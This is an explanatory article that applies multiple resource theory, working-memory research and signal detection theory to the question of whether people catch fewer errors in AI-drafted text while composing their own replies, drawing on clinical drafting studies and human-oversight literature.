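# Does multiple resource theory predict that people review AI-written text less accurately while writing their own?

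## Reviewing AI text while writing, and how accuracy is measured

In psychologist Christopher Wickens's version of multiple resource theory, people have several separate, limited mental resources, and two tasks done at the same time interfere more when they need the same ones. Checking AI-written text while writing one's own seems to be a clear case, because both tasks use words, use the eyes and take effort. If the theory holds for this pair, people should catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, or write worse, than when they do either task alone.

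*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer patients' questions about cataract surgery, in one condition by editing drafts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. When editing, the surgeons had to judge the model's sentences and also produce the text that the patient would read. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye, and the surgeon rewrote it because some steps of the operation do use needles. Another draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week. The surgeon would have said two, but he left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong". The surgeons changed 34 of 144 drafts.

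Multiple resource theory predicts that people review AI text less accurately while writing their own if the two tasks overlap in time. In much review, though, people alternate between the tasks, reading, stopping to type a correction, and reading on. The prediction is weaker for alternating work, and depends on what the person still has in mind from one task while doing the other. The prediction alone does not show whether the loss occurs in real writers or in people who oversee AI.

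### Three ways of combining the two tasks

"Reviewing while writing" can describe different arrangements. In simultaneous work, a person does both tasks at once. For example, a doctor might dictate a letter while scanning an AI summary, or a touch-typist might finish a sentence while already reading an AI draft in another window.

Alternating between reviewing and writing within one document is probably the more familiar arrangement. The person reads a passage, decides what to do with it, writes something, and goes back to reading. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a reply in which the physician kept the first paragraph of the AI draft unchanged and added more patient-specific information to the second. A physician can produce such a reply without reading and composing at the same time.

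Reading AI text while holding an unfinished sentence in mind falls between these two. Suppose a doctor has typed "You can start swimming again after" and looks up at the AI draft to find the part about swimming. She is still writing in the sense that she has to keep the rest of her own sentence in mind while she judges the draft. An observer would record a switch from writing to reading, though, because her hands are still.

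Whether someone read the whole draft before typing or switched between reading and typing can't be determined from the finished reply or the total time. The surgeons spent about 50 seconds on average on each answer they edited, starting from drafts of roughly 356 characters. That is enough time to read the draft carefully once and then type, or to switch between the two a dozen times.

The balance of reading and writing also varies widely. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In three trials inside live health-record systems, clinicians used about 12%, 18% and 20% of the drafts, so they wrote most of their replies without one. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing a draft would need to become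 the reply an expert clinician would have written. Three small language models, given minimal guidance, drafted replies to 300 real patient messages. Only 7% of the draft content matched the expert's reply, and the drafts covered about a quarter of what the expert wanted to tell the patient. A clinician who insisted on her own reply would therefore mostly be writing, while the eye surgeons, who left three-quarters of drafts untouched, were mostly reading. The studies involved different models, patients and clinicians, so the gap doesn't measure carelessness, but it does mean that a single label covers tasks with very different amounts of writing.

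### Why oversight of AI relies on human review

Many plans for managing the risks of AI rely on a person noticing when the system is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its output or use creates a risk. They treat error detection as one route to effective oversight, but one that works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can spot them, and the available interventions help. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

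The European Union has written this expectation into law. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output (automation bias), and disregard, override or reverse that output. According to the copy of *Article 14* in the AI Act Documents collection, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. It covers a tool that drafts text only if the tool counts as high-risk.

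The article does not address what else the overseer is doing at the time. This matters because in much office work the overseer and the user are the same person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that someone working with an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) must pursue their own goal while supervising the agent, and that current interfaces do not support the load this puts on working memory. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act, arguing that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Writing a reply under one's own name would be part of that context.

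*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes that substantive review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one requires, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito offers this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and acknowledges that fatigue or overload can reduce effective capacity below the nominal figure. If writing interferes with review, it would also reduce effective capacity, because people would scrutinize text less in an hour split between reviewing and writing than in an hour spent only on review.

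### Working memory and the dual-task experiment

Working memory is the limited system that holds and manipulates information for seconds at a time. In 1974, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the most widely used account of it, which divides the single short-term store of earlier theories into three parts.

The phonological loop holds words as inner speech. Their sounds fade quickly from its store unless silent repetition refreshes them. Printed words enter the loop too, because adult readers usually name them silently. Having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud, a technique called articulatory suppression, blocks this process and worsens memory for verbal material. The visuo-spatial sketchpad holds what things look like and where they are, such as the position of a paragraph on a page. The central executive directs attention and switches between tasks, whatever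 their content. It is the least settled part of the model; later work suggests several executive functions that vary independently from person to person. In 2000, Baddeley added a fourth part, the episodic buffer, which combines words, images and long-term memories into a single scene or story.

Much of the evidence for separate verbal and visual stores came from dual-task experiments, in which people do each of two tasks alone and then both together. Dual-task interference is the drop in speed or accuracy when people do both tasks together instead of one alone. Baddeley and Hitch's successors found that people did nearly as well on a verbal task and a visual task together as on each alone, but did worse when both tasks used the same store.

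If a reviewer finds half of the errors in an AI draft while writing a reply, the writing may have distracted her, or the errors may have been hard to find. Only a single-task baseline, her score on comparable text without the writing, can separate these possibilities. The experimenter also needs a baseline for the writing, because people can divide their effort between the two tasks in different proportions. Each person's division is called an allocation policy. Someone determined to write well may maintain the quality of the writing and review less accurately, while someone else under the same resource conflict may do the reverse. An experiment that scored only the review would find a large loss in the first person and none in the second.

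Accuracy measurements should also account for reading time. A person who has five minutes for both tasks spends less than five minutes reading, and will probably miss errors as a result, even if the tasks share no resources.

Studies of everyday AI use rarely fit this design. Sharma and colleagues compared surgeons writing from scratch, editing a draft directly, and instructing the model to revise it. No condition had surgeons check drafts without also being responsible for the final text. The comparison can show which workflow gives better answers (both kinds of editing beat writing from scratch on rated accuracy), but not whether composing made the surgeons worse at checking.

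### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an experimenter gives a reviewer an AI text containing 100 factual claims, 20 of them wrong. When she has no other task, the reviewer flags 14 of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 8 of the right ones. On a comparable text, while also writing a reply, she flags 10 wrong claims and 4 right ones. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

She judges 86 of the 100 claims correctly both times. Alone, she is correct on 14 wrong claims and 72 right ones; while writing, she is correct on 10 and 76. But she misses 10 errors while writing, compared with 6 alone. An editor who looked only at her flags might think she had improved, since 71% of them are justified when she is writing and 64% when she is not.

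Signal detection theory, a standard framework for decisions on uncertain evidence, breaks such results down into the reviewer's sensitivity and her criterion. Each claim gives her some impression that it is wrong. This impression is stronger on average for wrong claims, but it varies for both wrong and correct ones. She flags a claim when the impression passes a threshold she has set, more or less knowingly. A flagged error is a hit, and a flagged correct claim is a false alarm. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart her impressions of wrong and correct claims lie. Her criterion, written c, is where she puts the threshold.

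Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the usual formulas. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong claims from right ones at all. A positive c means that she leans towards leaving claims unflagged.

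When she works alone, her hit rate is 14/20, or 0.70, and her false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 0.10. The z-values are 0.52 and −1.28, so d′ is about 1.81 and c is about 0.38. While she is writing, her hit rate is 0.50 and her false-alarm rate is 0.05, giving z-values of 0 and −1.64.

| | Wrong claims flagged (of 20) | Right claims flagged (of 80) | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
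| Review alone | 14 | 8 | 86% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Review while writing | 10 | 4 | 86% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Both measures changed. If only the criterion had risen, with sensitivity staying at 1.81, her hits would have dropped from 14 to between 10 and 11. If only sensitivity had fallen, she would have had about 13. Most of the extra misses in this example therefore occurred because she wanted stronger evidence before objecting, and only a small part because she had become worse at telling true from false.

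"Losing accuracy" can therefore mean catching fewer errors, discriminating less well between errors and correct text, or being right less often overall, and these don't always change together. In Wixted's example, which shows the opposite of the invented one, two people score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test, but both have a d′ of 2.0. They differ only in how readily they answer yes.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also affects the remedy. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change of criterion, and the remedies based on this finding would have failed if the inspectors had been losing sensitivity. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same analysis for people who oversee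 AI, and suggests that features of the task, the system and the person may influence each measure. The surgeon who let the hair-washing advice stand seems to have had a high criterion, since he had noticed the difference and reported editing "only where there was strong disagreement". One remark in a focus group is not enough to confirm this.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, and researchers cannot test that assumption with a simple flag-or-pass task. A perfect hit rate or a false-alarm rate of zero has no z-value, so researchers need more trials or a small correction. Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 20 wrong claims and 80 right ones, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.35, roughly twice the difference between the two values. An experimenter would need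 many reviewers, or many more claims, before treating the fall from 1.81 to 1.64 as real.

Studies also need to record false alarms, which are correct passages that reviewers flag as errors. Researchers often plant errors in a text and count how many of them reviewers find, which is a sound measure of how many they miss. But unless they also count the same reviewers' false alarms, they can't tell whether a low score comes from poor sensitivity or a high criterion.

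## How multiple resource theory predicts interference between two tasks

Multiple resource theory began as an amendment to a simpler idea, that people divide one limited supply of mental effort among whatever they are doing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave this idea its best-known form in *Attention and Effort* (1973). In his account, two tasks of any kind interfere when together they demand more effort than the person can supply. For example, a driver chatting to a passenger usually stops talking while turning into traffic, because the turn needs effort that the conversation was using.

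Kahneman thought that people have only limited control over how much effort they put into a task. He and two colleagues had people do an easy task and a harder one for stakes of two or ten cents, and measured their pupils, which widen with effort. The higher stake made a marginal difference to pupil size in the easy task and none in the harder one. Pupil size depended instead on the difficulty of the task. Kahneman compared this to using a toaster, where the owner decides to make toast but the toaster's wiring determines how much current it draws.

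People have some control over which task gets the effort. Kahneman listed four influences on this allocation policy: lasting dispositions, such as attending to sudden movement or one's own name; momentary intentions; level of arousal; and an apparent tendency to complete one task when two together demand too much effort.

Kahneman acknowledged that a single supply of effort could not explain all the evidence. People who monitor two things at once tend to do worse if both come through the same sense than if they watch one and listen to the other. He called this structural interference, which occurs when both tasks need the same mechanism of perception or response. He concluded that a full theory of attention would have to include it.

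Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, built such mechanisms into the theory. They proposed that people have several, each with its own capacity, and took their mathematics from economics. (The journal version (1979) is the one that later researchers usually cite.) A person doing two tasks is like a farmer who grows corn and rice and has to divide land, labour, water and fertiliser between them. If Rx and Ry are the amounts of a resource that tasks x and y receive, and RL is the limit on that resource, then

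Rx + Ry ≤ RL

If a person has a single supply of effort, then once she reaches its limit, she can do better at one task only by taking effort from the other. If she has several mechanisms, each with its own limit, two tasks that need different mechanisms interfere little with each other. Similarly, a farmer whose corn needs mostly land and whose rice needs mostly water gives up little of either crop by growing both.

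Navon and Gopher also defined a task's demand as the resources a person needs to reach a chosen level of performance, so demand varies with the level chosen. Following a moving target, for example, demands more of someone who tolerates less error. By the same reasoning, proofreading should demand more of someone who wants to catch every mistake than of someone looking only for the embarrassing ones.

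### The four dimensions of Wickens's model

Navon and Gopher's mathematics works for any list of mechanisms, and most researchers now use the list that Christopher Wickens supplied. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens (2008) describes comparing more than 50 dual-task studies to find out why people can do some pairs of tasks together better than others. People did better when the two tasks used different mental structures. In some of these pairs, making one task harder did not affect the other at all. This is hard to explain with a single supply of effort, since a harder task should take effort away from the other.

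Wickens first sorted resources by stage of processing. Perceiving and thinking, including working memory, draw on one set of resources, while choosing and carrying out actions draw on another. A cook can stir a sauce while someone reads out the next step of a recipe. She will have more trouble listening while she works out how many eggs she needs for six people, because understanding the instructions and calculating both draw on the first set.

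Interference also depends on whether the two tasks use the same code, verbal or spatial. In Wickens's theory, verbal and spatial material use different resources in perception, working memory and action. Someone repeating a phone number to herself can probably fit suitcases into the boot of a car without forgetting the number. She is more likely to forget it if she has to read a list of street names.

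Modality, the difference between seeing and hearing, applies only to perception. A driver follows spoken directions more easily than written ones because the road already occupies her eyes. But tasks that use different senses can still interfere with each other. Someone who reads an email while a colleague is talking will probably miss part of what the colleague says, because both tasks involve perceiving language.

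Wickens later divided vision into two channels. Focal vision, mostly at the centre of gaze, picks up fine detail such as print. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and registers movement and orientation. Because these channels are separate, people can usually read their phones while walking down a corridor.

Wickens kept these four dimensions because each corresponds to a division in the brain's anatomy and to a choice a designer can make, such as keyboard or voice, or text or speech. The number four is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and other researchers have divided resources differently. David Boles, for example, used a statistical technique called factor analysis and arrived at 17.

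### Evidence for separate verbal and spatial resources

To test whether verbal and spatial tasks use different resources, an experimenter has to keep the other dimensions the same. Eggemeier and Stadler did this with 12 students in *Processing Resources and Timesharing Performance*. Each student memorised a bar chart and compared it with a second one 18 seconds later. During the wait, letters appeared one per second, and the student judged whether each belonged to a set of two or four letters memorised earlier. Both tasks used the same screen and keypad, and both relied on memory, so they differed mainly in code (spatial or verbal).

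Making the letter task harder did not significantly affect the students' speed or accuracy with the charts, and making the charts harder did not significantly affect their performance with the letters. Eggemeier and Stadler also asked the students to give 75% of their attention to one task or the other. When the students favoured the charts, they made more mistakes with the letters but got no better at the charts. If both tasks had drawn on the same resource, the attention taken from the letters should have improved their performance with the charts.

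The students still made more chart errors when they did both tasks than when they did the charts alone. With only 12 students, the experiment could also have missed small effects. Its main weakness is that it didn't pair two tasks in the same code. The results suggest that a verbal task and a spatial task compete very little, but they can't show that two verbal tasks would have competed more.

Klapp and Netick (1988), in *Multiple Resources for Processing and Storage in Short-Term Working Memory*, made that comparison. They presented eight of the digits from 1 to 9 in random order. In one task, people then saw one of those digits and had to name the digit that had followed it, so they had to remember the order. In the other, they had to work out which digit was missing. Klapp and Netick expected the order task to rely on the sounds of the digits and the missing-digit task to rely on something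 more visual or spatial.

| Second task | Correct on digit order | Correct on missing digit |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the digits aloud (baseline) | 73% | 82% |
| Saying "la" with each digit | 38% | 75% |
| No second task (baseline) | 71% | 87% |
| Moving a joystick at right angles to a moving symbol | 32% | 45% |

Saying "la" halved the score on digit order and barely affected the other task, as the theory predicts. The joystick results fit less well. The joystick did slightly more damage to the missing-digit task, and the difference was statistically significant, but it also cut scores on digit order by 39 points, although one task was spatial and the other apparently verbal. The joystick task may simply have been very demanding. Another possibility is that verbal and spatial tasks share a general resource as well, the question behind *Do Mental Processes Share a Domain-General Resource?*

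Klapp and Netick's two memory tasks both used digits and had people answer by pressing a single key, but saying "la" disrupted only one of them. A task's code therefore depends on how people do the task, so an observer can't always identify the code from the material.

Castle (2007) found a clearer exception when people combined a task using touch or the sense of body position with one using sight or hearing. Their performance fell when the two tasks used different codes but not when the codes matched, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Wickens's four dimensions do not include touch, which he lists as an open problem, so this result casts less doubt on predictions about tasks that use sight and hearing.

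### Scoring a pair of tasks

Wickens (2008) gives a simple formula for the total interference between two tasks:

total interference = demand of task 1 + demand of task 2 + resource conflict

Each task scores 0 for demand if it is automated, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. Resource conflict is the number of dimensions, from 0 to 4, on which the two tasks use the same resource, for example if both are verbal or both are visual. Predicted interference is the sum of the two demand scores and the conflict score, so it ranges from 0 to 8.

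Suppose a driver in heavy traffic receives a short message, either as text on a screen or as speech. With illustrative scores, the calculation looks like this:

| | Reads the message | Hears the message |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of driving in traffic | 2 | 2 |
| Demand of understanding the message | 1 | 1 |
| Same stage (both need perception and thought) | 1 | 1 |
| Same code (driving is spatial, the message verbal) | 0 | 0 |
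| Same modality | 1 | 0 |
| Same visual channel (print and hazards both need focal vision) | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** |

The formula predicts more interference from the written message. The scores only rank the combinations, so a score of 6 does not mean 50% more interference than a score of 4.

Because the formula adds demand and overlap, two automated tasks that overlap on all four dimensions score 4, the same as two difficult tasks that do not overlap at all. This is odd, since tasks that need almost no resources should have little to compete for. Wickens describes the formula as a simplified version of the calculations in workload-prediction software, and it is probably safest to use it for comparing pairs of similar difficulty. The formula also treats demand as fixed, whereas in Navon and Gopher's account, demand rises with the standard a person is trying to reach.

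The total does not show which task's performance will drop. That depends on the allocation policy, the third component of Wickens's model. Navon and Gopher would explain this policy by how much the person values the result of each task.

### Tests of the model in driving and virtual reality

Horrey and Wickens (2003), in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control*, tested a more detailed version of the model on data from 25 people in a driving simulator. The participants drove on city streets, straight rural roads and curved rural roads while reading back phone numbers of four, seven or ten digits. The numbers appeared on a display just below the horizon or on a screen near the middle of the dashboard, or came through the car's speakers. This gave nine combinations of road type and presentation method.

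Horrey and Wickens scored each task's demand on eight separate resources. City driving scored 2 for focal vision, for example, and a straight rural road scored 1. They also gave each pair of resources a conflict value. Two tasks that both required speech received the maximum of 1.0, since a person can't say two things at once. Even tasks with little in common received 0.2, because doing any two tasks together causes some interference.

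Based on difficulty alone, the spoken numbers should have interfered most, because their demand scores added up to 6, compared with 3 and 4 for the two visual displays. But speech had lower conflict scores because it left the drivers' eyes free. The model's prediction for each combination depended on the balance between demand and conflict.

Horrey and Wickens then compared the predictions with the measured interference. The model explained 98% of the variation in how much more slowly drivers responded to unexpected hazards. For the phone-number task, Wickens's 2008 article reports 92%, while the original paper reports 85% for response times. The model explained only 2% for lane keeping.

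The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only three data points. Hazards were rare, so Horrey and Wickens averaged the results across the three kinds of road, leaving one point for each way of presenting the numbers. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would fit a straight line that closely about one time in eleven. The 85% figure for the phone-number task is better evidence because it rests on all nine combinations of road and presentation.

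Wickens gives two reasons for the model's failure on lane keeping. The first is that the version he tested did not separate focal from ambient vision, and drivers can use ambient vision to stay in lane while they glance down at a screen. However, the scoring table in the 2003 paper has separate columns for focal and ambient vision, although it merges this distinction with the one between verbal and spatial material. The second reason, and the only one in the original paper, is that drivers prioritized lane keeping, so the interference affected their other tasks instead.

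This second explanation is plausible, but Horrey and Wickens reached it after seeing the results. The drivers were supposed to prioritize avoiding hazards as well as controlling the car safely, but they still responded to hazards more slowly. If a researcher can explain any missing interference by saying people protected the task, the model becomes hard to refute. A stricter test would set or measure people's priorities separately and then check whether the interference appears in the task they care less about.

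El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues (2025) tested the model more recently in *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR*. In their study, 39 people followed a moving target in virtual reality while doing a task with digits. A version of the model that included both task difficulty and resource conflict fitted the results better than one that included only difficulty. This is evidence against a single supply of effort, because if there were only one, the difficulty of the two tasks should be enough to predict the interference. Performance fell more on the digit task than on the tracking, which El Iskandarani and colleagues take as a sign that people prioritized the tracking.

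The predictions improved again when the researchers added a penalty for the distance between the two tasks in the visual field. People can't look closely at two distant places at once, so they lose time, and perhaps information, by looking back and forth. A literature review in *Codes and Modalities in Multiple Resources* (1988) had already suggested that this scanning accounts for most of the extra interference between two visual tasks when they are far apart. Some of the interference that looks like competition for mental resources may therefore come from eye movements.

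Even the advantage of using different senses depends on what makes a task hard. In El Iskandarani, Bolton and Riggs (2025), *Multitasking Tug-of-War*, people followed a target while watching or listening for signals. Presenting the signals faster increased interference with detection, whether people saw or heard them. Making the signals harder to tell apart from distractors increased interference only when people saw them. The simple formula gives both kinds of difficulty the same demand score, so it would not predict this difference.

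### The limits Wickens sets on the theory

Wickens intends his model for comparing conditions, such as two designs for a dashboard. It can predict that one design will cause more interference than the other, but not how many hazards a driver will miss or whether that number is acceptable.

The theory also matters only when two tasks together overload a person. Below that point she has capacity to spare, so sharing a resource should impair her performance little. Kahneman, by contrast, expected some interference well before people reached their limit, although perhaps none when the load was very light. Wickens admits that researchers have no single scale of demand that shows where overload begins.

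A lack of interference between two tasks is hard to interpret. If people do two verbal tasks together as well as they do each alone, the tasks may use different resources, or they may share one but be too easy to overload it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by making one task steadily harder. If the tasks share a limited resource, interference should eventually appear, and sooner than it would if an equally demanding spatial task replaced one of them.

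Wickens also says that researchers don't fully understand what drives the allocation policy outside the laboratory. Experimenters can tell people which task to put first, but elsewhere people get absorbed in one task and neglect another, or let an interruption pull them away from something more important. Sound can be particularly disruptive. According to the 1988 review, a sudden sound can take attention from a continuous visual task, so people handle the sound well and the visual task badly. A formula that predicts less interference when one task is moved from the eyes to the ears doesn't account for this effect.

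Finally, two tasks can interfere because people mix up their contents. In Wickens's example, someone has to hold one set of digits in memory while perceiving another. She may remember a digit correctly but assign it to the wrong task, and more spare capacity would not necessarily prevent the mistake. Navon and Miller, in *The Role of Outcome Conflict in Dual-Task Interference*, develop a related explanation, in which the results of one task disrupt the other. Similarity can also help, since people can sometimes do two tasks together more easily when both concern the same object.

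Confusion between similar contents is a particular problem for experiments on processing code (verbal or spatial), because two verbal tasks usually have more similar contents than a verbal task and a spatial one. Confusion and competition for shared resources therefore both predict more interference between the verbal tasks. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep both tasks verbal and equally difficult while changing only how similar their contents are, for example by pairing a text about eye surgery with either another text about eye surgery or one about train timetables. If interference were much lower with the timetables, confusion would explain much of the interference between the two surgery texts.

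## What the theory predicts for reviewing while writing

Wickens does not score reviewing against writing in his 2008 article, but his formula is simple enough to apply to them. The scores below use his rules, though someone else could reasonably code the tasks differently.

Suppose a doctor checks an AI draft in one window while she writes her own reply in another. To check the draft, she reads it, understands each claim and compares it with what she knows. This task is verbal and visual, uses focal vision, and belongs to the stage of perceiving and thinking. Writing uses the same resource on all four dimensions, because she chooses words, keeps the sentence in mind and rereads it on the screen as she writes. Both tasks are difficult, so each scores 2 for demand. Resource conflict adds 4 points, for a total of 8, the highest score the formula allows.

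Changing one feature at a time, while keeping each task's demand at 2, shows where the 8 comes from. If software reads the AI draft aloud while the doctor writes her own reply, the tasks no longer share a sense or a visual channel, and the total falls to 6. It falls no further because listening and composing both need language. If she instead reads the draft while doing an equally hard visual task that doesn't use words, such as fitting furniture into a floor plan of the clinic, the total is 7.

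| Tasks done together | Demand | Same stage | Same code | Same modality | Same visual channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the AI draft, composing a reply | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **8** |
| Hearing the AI draft, composing a reply | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **6** |
| Reading the AI draft, arranging a floor plan | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **7** |

Under the formula, writing is the worst of these tasks to combine with reading an AI draft. Four of its eight points come from difficulty, two from both tasks using the eyes, and only one from both using words, which is the reason most people would give.

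The 6 for a draft read aloud may be too favourable. In *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources*, Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt had 36 students keep a moving cursor on target while repeating phone numbers aloud. The students responded sooner when they heard the numbers (0.62 seconds) than when they saw them beside the target (0.90 seconds), but their tracking error was 10% larger while they spoke. Hearing the numbers was better for both tasks only when compared with seeing them at least 15 degrees from the target, which is about 16 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Two windows side by side are often that far apart, so speech might help there. But a phone number lasts only seconds, and a doctor listening to a whole draft can't glance back at a sentence she half heard.

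### How much depends on the coding

The one-point gap between writing and the floor plan disappears if the scorer treats writing as typing. Typing belongs to the stage of carrying out actions, which review doesn't use, so writing and review would score 7 together, the same as the floor plan and review. If the scorer also treats the floor plan as moving a mouse, its score drops to 6 and the gap returns.

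A strict scorer could lower the total further, to 5, because a pure response has no modality or visual channel to share, so typing would have only its verbal code in common with review. Typing may not share even that code, because Wickens illustrates the verbal-spatial division of actions with speech and manual control. In *Codes and Modalities in Multiple Resources*, manual responses interfered more than spoken ones with a spatial tracking task. If typing counts as spatial because it is manual, the pair scores 4, the lowest possible total for two difficult tasks.

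The same two activities can therefore score anything from 4 to 8. Coding writing as a finger movement fits composing poorly, because composing also requires working out what to say. The low scores suit someone copying out an address or typing the last words of a sentence she has already settled. A doctor writing a reply probably switches between composing and this kind of typing several times a minute, which a single score for "writing" doesn't reflect.

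The score of 8 also assumes that the writer watches her own text. If she touch-types and keeps her eyes on the AI draft while she composes, the two tasks share only stage and code, and the score is 6. To get all four conflict points, she must look back and forth between the texts, so some of her performance loss would come from eye movements.

In the detailed model from the driving simulator, review can conflict as much with the floor plan as with writing, so the model doesn't settle whether writing interferes more. Horrey and Wickens set the conflict value at 0.8 when both tasks need verbal thinking and at 0.6 when one needs verbal and the other spatial thinking. Suppose review needs focal vision and verbal thinking, writing needs both of these plus a manual response, and the floor plan needs focal vision, spatial thinking and a manual response. If the unprinted half of their table mirrors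 the printed half, the values for every combination of these demands add up to 3.4 for review with either task.

The tie arises because, in the published table, focal vision conflicts more with spatial thinking (0.7) than with verbal thinking (0.5), although Horrey and Wickens treat focal vision as the channel for letters and digits. The two values may be reversed, and swapping them gives writing the higher score, 3.8 to 3.4. Horrey and Wickens acknowledge that choosing the values takes some expertise, and here the choice determines whether the model predicts any special problem with writing.

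### From a score to an actual loss

The formula only ranks combinations, so we can't use a score of 8 to predict how many more errors the doctor will miss. The score also doesn't show whether she would miss them because her sensitivity fell or because her criterion rose. A fall in sensitivity is the more natural reading, since a reviewer who puts less effort into each claim should be less able to tell which ones are wrong. But she might also raise her criterion, because she has to find time to type a correction for every error she flags. If an experimenter found only a higher criterion, the case for resource conflict would be weak.

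Whether the doctor checks less accurately while writing depends on her capacity. Suppose she has 10 units of a resource for handling words, and checking a draft to her usual standard takes 6. Adding a line about parking takes 2 more, so she should still check as well as she would alone. Explaining a surgical complication from scratch takes 7, which brings the total to 13, 3 more than she has. These units are invented, and the simple formula can't show whether she has exceeded her capacity, because a demand score of 2 means only that a task is difficult.

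The allocation policy determines which task gets too few resources. If the clinic closes in ten minutes and the patient is waiting, she may give the writing its full 7 units and check the draft with the remaining 3. Her reply would read as well as usual, but she would miss more of the AI's errors. If her supervisor has told her that checking comes first, she may give the check its full 6 units and write with the remaining 4. She would then catch as many errors as she does when only checking, but her explanation might be clumsy or late. Resource conflict is the same in both cases, but she reviews the AI's text less accurately only when the deadline leads her to put writing first.

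There is some reason to expect the doctor's checking to suffer more often than her writing, because she can see that her sentence is unfinished, but a missed error looks just like correct text. Tsang and Wickens (1983), in *The Effects of Task Structures, Dynamics of Difficulty Changes*, discuss Kahneman's similar suggestion that people may allocate effort badly because they misjudge how far their performance falls short of what a task demands. They also note that people in an earlier study still allocated effort badly when they had continuous feedback on their performance, so misjudgement can't be the whole explanation.

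Tsang and Wickens's own experiment suggests that overlap between tasks has one advantage. Twenty students tracked a moving target as their priority task while doing either a second tracking task or a verbal memory task. They did worse overall when the tasks had more in common, but they tended to protect the priority task better and benefited more from coaching in how to divide their effort. Presumably, effort taken from one tracking task helped with the other, whereas effort taken from remembering words did not. If the same holds for two verbal tasks, which the experiment didn't include, telling people to put checking first should work fairly well when they are also writing.

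More effort doesn't help with every error. Navon and Gopher borrow the term "data-limited" for tasks in which extra resources no longer improve performance. If an AI draft gives the wrong date for an appointment and the doctor has no access to the calendar, she will miss the error whether she devotes 3 or 6 units to checking. At the other extreme, she will probably notice a draft addressed to the wrong patient however busy she is. Writing while she reviews should mainly make her miss errors between these extremes, such as a recovery time that is wrong for this operation but right for a similar one.

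### The three ways of combining the tasks

The prediction applies most directly when the doctor reviews and writes at the same time. The score is 8 if she looks at both texts and 6 if she composes without looking at her own.

The tasks conflict less when she holds an unfinished sentence in mind while reading the AI draft. Remembering a few words is easier than composing them, so it might score 1 for demand. It uses the same stage and code as review but doesn't need vision. The total is 5, or 4 if she is remembering something spatial, such as where on the page a paragraph should go.

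Some writing tools create this situation by design. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI assistant. Its suggestions appeared at the cursor after the writer paused for one or two seconds, when they were likely to be planning their next words. One participant was "trying to frame a sentence in my mind" when a suggestion arrived. Another said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

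The second writer seems to have dropped his own sentence instead of holding it in mind. If so, nothing competed with the review, and his writing suffered instead. Participants also told Bhat and colleagues that judging a suggestion took less effort than composing, but they mostly considered whether they agreed with it. That is a low standard for a check, and in Navon and Gopher's terms a low standard means low demand. The theory would predict little interference here even if the writers accepted false statements, which the study didn't measure.

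If the doctor finishes each sentence before she reads the next part of the draft, carries nothing over from one task to the other, and has enough time for both, the theory predicts no loss from resource conflict. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) treats this alternation as a separate kind of multitasking and examines which task people choose to do next. It pools results from 31 experiments. People stayed with their current task about 60% of the time, and when they chose between an easier and a harder task, they picked the easier one about 63% of the time. There was little evidence on whether a task's priority affected these choices, and one of the three studies that tested it found only a small influence. A doctor who alternates might therefore check badly because she puts off going back to the draft. The formula for interference doesn't cover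 that failure of task management.

### Light edits and fresh composition

If the doctor keeps the AI's text and only changes "one week" to "two weeks", the writing is easy and scores 1 for demand. The total is 7, compared with 8 for composing a new explanation, so the theory predicts that she will check or write less well when she composes. The light edit and the difficult floor plan both total 7, but this means little because the formula is unreliable when the two tasks in a pair differ in difficulty.

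Light editing may not compete with review. The doctor changes "one week" because she has checked it and found it wrong, so she is editing the same words she is judging. Rewording a sentence might even make her read it more closely. Writing a new paragraph about swimming is different because she has to find words that aren't in the draft while the draft is in front of her.

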